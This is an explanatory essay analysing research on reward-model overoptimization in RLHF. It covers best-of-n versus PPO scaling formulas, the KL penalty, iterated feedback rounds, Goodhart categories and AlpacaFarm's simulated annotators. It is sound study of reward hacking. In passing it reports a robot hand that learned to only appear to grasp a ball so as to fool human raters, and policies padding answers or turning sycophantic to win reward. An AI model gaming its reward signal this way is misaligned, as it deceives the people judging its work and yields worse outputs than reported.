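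The proxy score is a better common axis because both methods optimize it. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against it. PPO at first needs a bigger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later overtakes best-of-n and peaks at a higher gold score.

### The KL penalty

Engineers add a KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimization, so its effect here is the study's most surprising result. The researchers ran PPO with several values of the penalty's weight, λ, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each.

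The penalty did limit how far the policy moved. With a high λ, the KL divergence leveled off during training instead of continuing to grow. This effect can be large. When Stiennon and colleagues trained three summarization policies from the same starting point against the same reward model, the final divergence was 3.8 nats with λ = 0.10, 9.4 with λ = 0.07 and 19 with λ = 0.05.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but no measurable gain in gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Plotted against KL divergence, the gold scores of all the runs followed the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping, because stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same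 gold score.

One reader in the forum thread wrote that he had expected the penalty and early stopping to affect overfitting to the reward model differently. He had good reason to, because training with a penalty optimizes the trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. An unpenalized run does not, so it will usually have a lower proxy score when it reaches the same divergence. If the proxy is still informative at that distance, one would expect some of the difference to appear in the gold score, but in this experiment none did.

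Gao and colleagues trust this result least and warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the initial policy even when λ is zero. Their λ = 0 runs were therefore still restrained, and a different reinforcement learning algorithm could behave differently. They write that they don't know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

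A recent experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with the idea that the penalty works by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters using RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO, and measured quality with two 8-billion-parameter gold reward models. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then leveled off while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score fell from its peak by at most 0.007 standard deviations at λ = 0.01 and 0.05, and by 0.067 in an exploratory run at λ = 0.001. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty, but the evidence for this is weak because the drop in their other runs ranged from 0 to 0.10. They also didn't compare gold scores at equal KL divergence, so they didn't test the 2022 finding itself.

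With the one algorithm and one set of defaults tested, the KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given KL distance. A penalty can still be useful when nobody is measuring true quality, because it can keep a run from going far past its peak.

### Limits that the authors state

All the reported results come from the InstructGPT environment. Gao and colleagues mention in a footnote that they saw visually similar curves with WebGPT's question-answering task, but they give no figures for it. They write that the study's main value depends on whether the results hold generally, and ask others to repeat it in different settings. They also studied only two optimization methods, and suggest testing beam search and other reinforcement learning algorithms.

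The simulation might differ from training with people because the reward models are correlated. The proxies and the gold model all use the GPT-3 architecture, and they may also make the same mistakes. If a proxy and the gold model both overrate confident nonsense, a policy that learns to write it will score higher on both, and the experiment will show an improvement even though a person would judge the answers worse.

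*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates its main limitation, the gap between the labels and what people actually want, with a robot hand from earlier OpenAI work. The hand learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. This fooled the people giving the feedback, so a reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would have rewarded the trick too. In the 2022 setup the gold score is correct by definition, so its curves can't show this kind of error.

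## Fitting the two curves and predicting the peak

Gao and colleagues summarize each optimization method with a formula for the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for PPO it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each curve has its own α and β, which depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. In the PPO formula, log d is zero at d = 1, so α is the gold score at a KL divergence of 1 nat. Comparing an α from one formula with an α from the other is therefore meaningless. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats would also change the PPO α by an amount that depends on β.

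### The choice of formulas

The researchers didn't derive these formulas from theory. They tried candidates on all their curves for proxy size and data size, and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. They acknowledge a flaw in the PPO formula in a footnote. Its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the gold score would rise at an infinite rate when the policy first starts to change.

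They tried two replacements with a finite slope at the origin. The first, d(α − β log(1 + d)), extrapolated substantially worse, and replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient. The second, a power law d(α − βd^γ), also has a third coefficient, the exponent γ, which was small in the best fits.

That last result helps explain the logarithm in the PPO formula. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the bracket in the power law becomes (α − β) − βγ log d, which is the PPO formula with relabeled coefficients. When γ = 1, the power law is the best-of-n formula. Both formulas therefore belong to one family, in which a larger γ makes the curve turn more sharply.

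The infinite slope matters little for a single fitted curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) that if gold scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than √2 σd. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and σ = 1, the PPO formula exceeds this limit only below a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats, where nobody would use it.

### Where the curves peak

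A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of α²/(4β). For PPO the slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracketed term in the formula then equals β, so the peak score is β times that distance.

The coefficients in these examples are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gold score there is 1.25. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the PPO curve peaks at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90.

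The formulas also give the distance at which the whole gain disappears. For best-of-n, the gain returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and for PPO at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. In the examples, these points are at 25 nats for best-of-n and 148 for PPO. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples to reach 25 nats, but a long PPO run can reach 148.

Gao and colleagues also plot the predicted best-of-n peak for proxies of different sizes, and their caption gives the maximum gold score as α/2β. The ICML version has the same caption. This is a mistake, because α/2β is the distance at which the peak occurs. In the example, it gives 2.5 for a curve that never rises above 1.25. The two expressions agree only when α = 2, which exceeds the limit of √2 for Gaussian gold scores with a variance of one. Someone probably copied the location of the peak into the caption in place of its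 height. The caption alone doesn't show whether the plotted values contain the same error, but readers can check by comparing them with the peaks of the measured curves before using them.

Errors in the coefficients matter more for PPO, because the ratio α/β is in an exponent. The next table keeps the invented values of α and changes only β:

| β | Best-of-n peak, α = 1 | PPO peak, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
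| 0.25 | 4.0 nats, score 1.00 | 7.4 nats, score 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 6.3 nats, score 1.25 | 20 nats, score 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 11 nats, score 1.67 | 106 nats, score 1.55 |

Reducing β from 0.20 to 0.15 less than doubles the KL divergence at the peak for best-of-n but multiplies it by five for PPO. A predicted PPO peak therefore needs an error range, which will probably be wide.

### How the coefficients change with the proxy

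For these fits, the researchers varied only the proxy's size and kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For both methods, β fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies gave later and higher peaks.

For PPO, Gao and colleagues found they could use a single α for every proxy size and still get a clean trend in β. All the PPO curves then pass through the same point at 1 nat and separate after it. Below 1 nat, the formula gives smaller proxies slightly higher gold scores than larger ones, which is probably an artifact of its bad behavior near the origin. With α shared, predicting the curve for a new proxy size requires only β, which can be estimated from the trend.

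The trend can't continue indefinitely, because if β falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it reaches zero at some finite size, beyond which the formulas have no peak. Some of the fall in β may also come from the proxies approaching the gold model's size, as the ICML version's limitation on lower bounds implies. A team with human labels and a proxy larger than 3 billion parameters therefore has little reason to trust a β estimated from this trend.

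The amount of training data affected both coefficients less regularly, and the researchers offered no formula for it, so a reader can use the study to estimate how a larger proxy would change the peak, but not how doubling the number of labels would.

### The advance prediction and the proxy scores

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it was proposed using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 before they were collected. The new data extended the range of d, the variable in the formula, by 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. This is a modest extrapolation, but it can cover the important part of a curve. The invented best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, so its decline would appear only in the new data.

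The PPO formula had no comparable test. The researchers report no R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) or prediction error for either formula, so readers must judge the fits from the plots.

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the scores curve slightly downward in d, and a linear fit predicted them poorly even though they look like a straight line. The formulas for the gold score also fit poorly, giving proxy scores that were too low at large KL divergences for both methods. Without a proxy formula, the laws can predict the gold score but not the gap between the two scores, which an engineer who sees only the proxy would most like to know.

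If proxy scores were Gaussian, the expected best of n draws would be between 1.28 and 1.35 standard deviations times d for every n from 2 to 10,000, so its plot against d would be almost a straight line. A downward bend suggests that very high proxy scores are rarer than a Gaussian distribution implies. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also starts from the distribution of scores. It assumes that the upper tail is Gaussian, estimates the tail from a small number of responses, and extrapolates to the best score at much larger n. Samples of 5,000 scores for a small Llama model's attempts at a competition mathematics problem were consistent with this assumption. The method could supply the missing proxy formula for best-of-n, but it does not help with PPO or the gold score.

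### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can collect fresh human comparisons during training and train a new reward model on them, so that the policy can't keep exploiting one proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues use the PPO formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. Adding up k rounds gives

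$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The gain over a single round is βd log k. At the peak of the invented PPO curve, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.62 to the gold score, so two rounds would raise it from 0.90 to 1.52.

The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which requires each new proxy to be as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the initial policy. It also assumes that distances add, so that k rounds of length d/k end at distance d from the start. The researchers base this second assumption on the roughly steady growth of d during their PPO runs.

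The formula's value grows without limit as k increases, because it contains log k. With more rounds, each one covers a shorter distance and falls in the region near the origin, where the PPO formula's infinite slope makes it wrong. The same calculation with the best-of-n formula gives d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Gao and colleagues expected their result to hold only up to some maximum k, and left finding that maximum to later research.

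Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest test so far in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of PPO with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. They used eight random seeds for most configurations.

The best results came from training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected and restarting the policy from its initial state every round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. Past about 200 nats, first-round policies fell to negative gold scores, while fourth-round policies stayed positive. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

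These results count against the first assumption, because a narrowing gap means that the coefficients improve between rounds. They can't test the second assumption, because the policy restarts each round and so doesn't accumulate distance.

Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying the policy over from one round to the next, which is what the formula describes. The KL divergence built up across rounds, but this approach performed worst, with an average gold score that stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs after prolonged training.

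That failure doesn't refute the formula. Each round lasted 6,000 PPO steps, long enough to overoptimize, whereas the formula divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds. If every round continues past the point where its gain is gone, the formula also predicts a lower score after each one. The harder problem is that overoptimized policies recovered poorly even with a new reward model. The formula has no term for this damage because it treats every round as a fresh start.

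Wolf and colleagues did not fit the βd log k term. A direct test would hold d fixed, divide it into one, two, four and eight rounds, and check whether each doubling raises the final gold score by the same amount. The test need not take much compute, since their four-round pipeline took about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 graphics processor, plus about 18 hours of scoring with the gold model.

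### Later refits and derivations

Aouad and colleagues address the gap that the 2022 study left on training data. They assume that responses have independent Gaussian gold scores with standard deviation σ, and that the proxy learns from M comparisons. Two limits then apply to the policy's gain. The first comes from the distance it may travel: at a KL divergence of D, it can gain at most σ√(2D). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the comparisons carry no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the top response among those, and the expected maximum of m Gaussian draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the average. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

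$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

They also construct a dataset and a proxy that reach this limit up to a constant factor. The practical advice is to grow the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 600 to 300,000 would justify only about 6 more nats.

The √D term matches the early part of the best-of-n curve, where the gold score is close to αd, but not the PPO formula, which starts more steeply. The bound also levels off and never falls, so it can replace the formulas for describing the rise and the height of the peak, but not the decline.

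To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score over values of n up to 8,192, using 128 test prompts. They then fitted straight lines to the peak score as a function of four rival quantities. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the results were:

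| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The test rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It barely separates √(log M) from log M, because each fit uses ten models and the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. When the curves are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, a paired test favored √(log M).

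Taking the highest score on a grid as the peak is also risky. If a good proxy is still improving at n = 8,192, where the grid ends, the true peak lies beyond the grid.

Other theoretical work concerns why the gold score falls at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that optimization won't lower true quality if the proxy's errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough. Extreme errors were rare in the reward models it tested, so the paper attributes the fall in the 2022 curves to a dependence between error and quality, with responses that have large errors in their favor tending to be worse. It doesn't explain why this dependence exists.

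*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* derives a similar trade-off for a softer version of best-of-n, which favors high-scoring responses without always taking the top one. Stronger selection improves one term of its bound on the true reward and worsens another, which depends on the reward model's error, so an intermediate strength is best. This is consistent with the true reward rising and then falling, though such a bound doesn't supply values for α and β.

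The true score doesn't have to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true score under best-of-n has at most one turning point, whether plotted against n or the KL divergence. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of the steady rise. A proxy that adds the same constant to every true score gets every score wrong but ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-n against it does no harm.

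The best-of-n formula can produce all four shapes if α and β are allowed to be negative. The PPO formula is more restrictive, because any positive β makes the curve rise and then fall. Fitting it to a run that only improves will usually still produce a peak beyond the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits win rates for direct preference methods with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

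### Before fitting the curves to new data

Before fitting, a researcher can quickly check the data by subtracting the initial policy's average score from each gold score, so that the curve starts at zero, and dividing the result, R, by d. R/d should be a straight line when plotted against d under the best-of-n formula, or against log d under the PPO formula, with slope −β in both cases. Dividing by a small d magnifies noise, so the leftmost points should get little weight.

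The data also need to extend past the peak. Suppose the true curve is the invented best-of-n example, and measurements cover only 1 to 4 nats, or n from about 6 to 150. The PPO formula with α = 0.80 and β = 0.29 stays within 0.03 of the true curve throughout that range. But the true curve peaks at about 6 nats with a gold score of 1.25, while the PPO formula predicts a peak at about 35 nats with a score of 1.7. Telling the two apart within the measured range would require errors of about 0.01, which takes around 10,000 prompts if the gold scores of selected responses vary by about one standard deviation from prompt to prompt. A few measurements at 8 or 10 nats would distinguish them with far fewer prompts.

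*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different curve. Most of its reinforcement learning runs covered only the early part of an S-shaped law, so the researchers fitted a straight line and used the full law only for the one model size with enough data. Similarly, if the gold score never turns down, the data support an estimate of the early slope but not a predicted peak.

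The number of plotted points is a poor measure of the evidence because the points are not independent. Every point on a best-of-n curve can come from the same stored responses, and the checkpoints of one PPO run share a training history. Resampling the prompts, repeating PPO with several seeds, and refitting the curves each time gives a more realistic error range by showing how far the peak moves.

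Trends across models need the same care. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fits six coefficients to 16 configurations and cautions that a high R² on so few does not establish a universal law. The researchers also chose not to use their earlier fits of KL curves as evidence, because they could no longer fully trace how the horizontal coordinates had been processed. Anyone who publishes α and β should therefore also publish the raw KL values and how they were estimated.

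Rival formulas should include the power law, whose exponent shows whether the data are closer to the best-of-n or the PPO shape, as well as a curve that levels off and one that keeps rising. The fair way to choose among them is by their error on data not used in the fit. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) treats predicting held-out data as the central part of any scaling-law study. Its fitted laws were accurate in Craftax, a game environment, but the best use of compute did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. For overoptimization, researchers should hold out the points at the largest KL divergences and write down the formula and the predicted peak before looking at them.

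## How the authors read their curves through Goodhart categories

The fitted formulas describe how the gold score rises and falls, but not why. To explain this, the 2022 preprint uses a classification of Goodhart effects and assigns parts of it to the coefficients α and β.

### The four categories

The classification began as a forum post by Scott Garrabrant, who listed "(at least) four different mechanisms" behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined each mechanism and gave a simple model of it. It defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimizes the proxy. In the table below, the basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others are from Manheim and Garrabrant.

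| Category | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the noise in it | A team drafts basketball players by height alone and gets tall players of mixed ability |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for, so its readings stop tracking wind damage |
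| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without raising the goal | A teacher changes students' grades, and nobody has learned more |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, which means ranking the available options by the proxy and keeping the top ones. Causal effects arise only when an intervention changes the proxy or something connected to it.

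*Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Regressional error seems the easiest to handle, because someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can discount its high scores. Extremal error is harder to anticipate, because the system's behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

### The mapping onto α and β

Gao and colleagues attribute regressional Goodhart to noise in the features that the proxy reward model relies on. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, while the gold score initially grows as αd. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

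They thought extremal Goodhart was mostly responsible for β, and illustrated it with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimization favors ever longer answers, past the point where extra length helps. In other experiments in the InstructGPT environment, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. β fell smoothly as proxy size increased, which they interpreted as a smooth improvement in the proxy's robustness.

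Answer length is also their example of causal Goodhart. In this example, length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so making an answer longer does not improve it. They expected causal error to look much like regressional error in the curves. They thought the models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, so they warned against extrapolating the laws to more capable models.

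The causal example doesn't quite fit Manheim and Garrabrant's original definition, which reserves the causal category for interventions and treats selection with an overlooked common cause as regressional or extremal. Best-of-n only selects among responses that the initial policy writes. Longer answers in that set still tend to be more informative, so selecting for length also raises average quality. PPO comes closer to an intervention, because it can teach the policy to pad its answers without adding information. If that happened, the gold score would rise less under PPO than under best-of-n for the same rise in proxy score. The study found this early in training, but PPO later overtook best-of-n, so the comparison doesn't show whether causal error occurred.

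### The regressional lemma

The mathematical support for the mapping is a lemma in the paper's appendix. Suppose the proxy score is the true score X plus noise Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The average true score of responses with proxy score c is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

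If both averages are zero, the true score has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, then the true score accounts for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the proxy's variance. A proxy score of 3 therefore predicts a true score of 2, with the remaining 1 due to noise, and a proxy score of 6 predicts a true score of 4.

The proof for normal noise is short. X and X + Z are jointly normal, so the best prediction of X from the proxy score is linear. Its slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Since X and Z are independent, that covariance is the variance of X, which gives the fraction in the formula.

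The lemma also covers other noise distributions if the noise stays within δ of its average. The formula is then an approximation, and its error shrinks faster than the variance of the noise as δ goes to zero. This extension is therefore of little use for a proxy with large errors.

Under the lemma's assumptions, the gold score can't fall while the proxy score rises. Best-of-n selects responses by proxy score alone, so in the example the average gold score of the selected responses is always two thirds of their average proxy score. Drawing more responses raises both. The same holds for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which reweights responses by their proxy scores alone. A simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* was consistent with the lemma. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the best-of-n choice rose steadily as n went from 1 to 65,536.

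In the 2022 study, the gold score fell while the proxy score rose, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. The preprint favors extremal Goodhart, but noise that breaks the lemma's assumptions can also make the gold score fall, even when that noise is independent of quality.

For example, suppose true scores are normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy scores 99% of responses perfectly. The other 1% trigger a glitch that adds 10 to their proxy score, whatever their quality. Best-of-n then gives these results:

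| n | Average true score of the selected response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 |

With 20 draws, usually no response is glitched, and selection works as intended. With 200 draws, usually at least one is glitched, and a glitched response wins even if it is mediocre. With 1,000 draws, about ten are glitched, and best-of-n picks the best of them. If glitches were much rarer, the experiment would end before the recovery, and the curve would only rise and fall.

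The lemma also doesn't cover heavy-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. The fall in the gold curve alone therefore doesn't identify extremal Goodhart.

### Problems with reading α as noise

Reading α as a measure of noise requires comparing it with the slope of the proxy score, but a straight line predicted the proxy scores poorly. When Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to the proxy scores instead, the proxy curves also had a β, though a much lower one than the gold curves. Under the lemma, the gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so it would bend too. If the proxy score were d(1.5 − 0.06d) and the fraction two thirds, the gold score would be d(1 − 0.04d),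 which has a positive β even without extremal error. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score is a cleaner test, because the lemma predicts a straight line and any bend would count against it.

The study rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities, and this calibration causes another problem. A noisy proxy needs a small scaling constant because a difference in its raw scores overstates the real difference between two responses. In the worked example, the best constant is about 0.6 if the gold probabilities come from scores with a variance of 1. A raw score of 3 becomes 1.8, slightly below the expected true score of 2. Calibration has removed the gap between the slopes, although a third of the variance in the proxy's scores is still noise.

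Anyone rerunning the study can measure the noise more directly by sampling many initial-policy responses to the same prompt and computing the squared correlation between their proxy and gold scores. Under the lemma, the squared correlation equals the fraction in the formula, which is two thirds in the example, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

For PPO, α also depends on the unit of KL divergence. Suppose a change of unit multiplies every distance by c, so that the new distance is d′ = cd. Substituting d = d′/c into the PPO formula gives

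$$R = \frac{d'}{c}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d'}{c}\right) = d'\left(\frac{\alpha + \beta\log c}{c} - \frac{\beta}{c}\log d'\right)$$

The curve has the same form as before, but the new α contains β log c, so part of the old β has moved into it. For the invented PPO curve from the previous section, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 in nats, the coefficients become:

| Unit of KL divergence | α | β |
|---|---|---|
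| 1 nat | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 bit (0.69 nats) | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 148 nats | 0 | 2.4 |

All three rows describe the same curve, but α is zero in the last one, so under the regressional reading the proxy's entire slope would be due to noise. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because a change of unit only rescales its coefficients to α/c and β/c². α is still the initial slope and β is still the bend.

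The finding that one α fits PPO runs for every proxy size also depends on measuring KL divergence in nats. In any other unit, α would include a multiple of β, which differs between proxy sizes, so each size would need its own α.

The unit problem also undermines a conclusion about repeated rounds of feedback. Gao and colleagues write that collecting fresh labels in k rounds doesn't affect any Goodhart effect captured by α, such as the regressional kind. Their formula for k rounds is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is the PPO formula with α replaced by α + β log k and β unchanged. One could just as well say, then, that the extra rounds improve only α. Their conclusion would follow from the best-of-n formula, where k rounds replace β with β/k and leave α unchanged.

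### What β could measure

The extremal reading of β is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They didn't measure how unusual the optimized responses were compared with the proxy's training data, or whether the proxy's errors grew as responses became more unusual.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In model insufficiency, a learned relationship is approximately right for ordinary cases but inaccurate at the extremes, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In a change of regime, the actual relationship between proxy and goal is different beyond some boundary. The two optimization methods may produce different kinds.

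Model insufficiency is the better match for best-of-n. The candidates come from the initial policy, and the proxies were also trained on policy samples, so the selected responses are rare but similar in kind to the training data. Best-of-60,000 typically selects a response in the top one in 60,000 for its prompt. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 responses, and only about three of those would rank that high, so the proxy has been trained on almost no such responses. PPO can produce text that the initial policy would almost never write, so a change of regime is also possible there. If so, β measures partly different failures in the two formulas.

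Researchers could test the extremal reading by rerunning the experiment with two proxies trained on the same number of gold-labeled comparisons. One would be trained only on ordinary pairs, and the other on a mix of ordinary pairs and pairs of responses that had already won a round of best-of-n. If extremal error causes most of the fall in gold score, the second proxy should have a clearly lower β.

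### The forum objection

A commenter on the forum post that announced the paper rejected the idea that terms in the scaling laws measure kinds of Goodhart. They saw no reason for the effects to be "so neatly" separable, but offered no example. Gao replied that at least one subset of regressional Goodhart can be cleanly separated, namely cases where the proxy is the gold score plus noise that satisfies the lemma's assumptions. He agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

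The objection is sound, and the change of unit provides the missing example for PPO because it moves part of β into α without changing the curve. Gao's defense of the subset also holds, but Gao claims only that noise of this kind would have a recognizable effect, and the study doesn't show that its proxies have such noise. Manheim and Garrabrant defined the four forms separately for clarity and noted that they often occur together. Their definitions give no reason to expect one coefficient per category.

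### The categories in later work

Most later authors discuss overoptimization without using the study's Goodhart categories. Of seven works from 2023 to 2026, only one names a category where it introduces or explains the effect. Seven works are too few to estimate how often citing papers in general name one.

The exception is *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which studies how a reward model's errors translate into a worse policy. It treats regressional Goodhart as the basic, unavoidable case and models it as independent normal noise, much as the lemma does. In its best-of-n experiments, the gold score hardly fell with one gold reward model, which the paper interprets as regressional error dominating. With another gold model, the score fell for nearly all proxies, which the paper attributes to more complex Goodhart effects. This is a sensible use of the lemma as a diagnostic, but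 it can indicate that simple noise doesn't fully explain a result without identifying what else is involved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* is the only one of the seven that reuses the PPO formula, and it doesn't use the Goodhart categories. It cites Manheim and Garrabrant once, in a remark about overfitting. But it does list two common explanations for overoptimization in RLHF that are close to the preprint's accounts of extremal and causal Goodhart: reward models may give high scores to poor responses unlike their training data, and they may learn spurious correlations.

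The other five also manage without the categories:

- *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) adopts the gold-model setup and describes the fall without classifying it.
- *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives its own relationship between KL divergence and true reward, and finds that the standard way of estimating rewards from limited data leads to overoptimization.
- Aouad and colleagues relate the effect to the amount of preference data behind the proxy.
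- *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it a form of Goodhart's law and goes no further.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, has a different division. It separates cases where the reward model's score rises as quality falls from cases where a model becomes verbose, sycophantic or rigid without measurable reward hacking.

One likely reason for the omission is that nobody needs the categories to run the experiment or fit the curves. The cuts in the ICML version may have contributed, but they can't fully explain it, because *Iterative Data Smoothing* cites the uncut 2022 version and still gives its own account of the fall.

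## Choosing a stand-in for human judgement: AlpacaFarm and later simulations

Anyone who reruns the 2022 experiment has to choose who or what will fill the role of the human judges. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model. A researcher can instead prompt a general language model to compare pairs of responses, or pay people for at least some of the judgments. This choice determines the experiment's cost and can also determine whether the true score falls at all.

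*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) directly compares prompted models with people. It introduces a Stanford toolkit for testing methods that learn from human feedback, which includes simulated annotators, an automatic evaluation and ready-made versions of methods such as PPO and best-of-n.

### Cost, noise and shared bias

Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. Their simulated annotators cost $12 per 1,000 in evaluation and $6 in training. In different places, the paper describes the simulated annotators as 25, 45 and 50 times cheaper. The evaluation price accounts for the 25 and the training price for the 50, but neither accounts for the 45.

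Once trained, a gold reward model needs only computing time, and it scores each response individually. This is a large advantage for best-of-n, because the usual estimator needs a true score for every stored response. With 1,024 responses to each of AlpacaFarm's 805 evaluation prompts, that takes about 824,000 judgments, which at the prices above would cost roughly $9,900 from simulated annotators and $247,000 from crowdworkers. Judging only the selected responses at a few values of n is much cheaper but gives a noisier curve.

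Prompted models and people usually compare two responses, which produces a win rate. The GPT-4 comparisons common in work on direct preference methods also produce one. A win rate can't exceed 100%, but a gold score has no upper limit, so values of α and β from the two kinds of measurement aren't comparable.

| Stand-in | Cost per 1,000 comparisons | Noise in the labels | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
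| Gold reward model | Computing time only | None, unless researchers add it | Errors in common with a proxy that has similar pretraining or data |
| Prompted language models | $6 to $12 | Low for a single prompt, adjustable for a pool | Favor the first response shown and text from the same model |
| Crowdworkers | $300 | High | Favor longer answers and lists |

### How AlpacaFarm imitates annotators

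AlpacaFarm has 13 simulated annotators, each an OpenAI model with its own prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older model. The prompts differ in their worked examples, their format and the number of response pairs per request. One GPT-4 annotator is prompted to prefer long responses and another to prefer short ones. All 13 sample their answers at random, so an annotator can judge the same pair differently the second time.

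To check the pool, Dubois and colleagues compared its labels with the majority vote of three crowdworkers. The pool matched the majority on 65% of pairs, another crowdworker matched it on 66%, and one GPT-4 prompt matched it on 68%. The pool also favored longer responses about as often as people did, picking the longer one 64% of the time, against 62% for crowdworkers.

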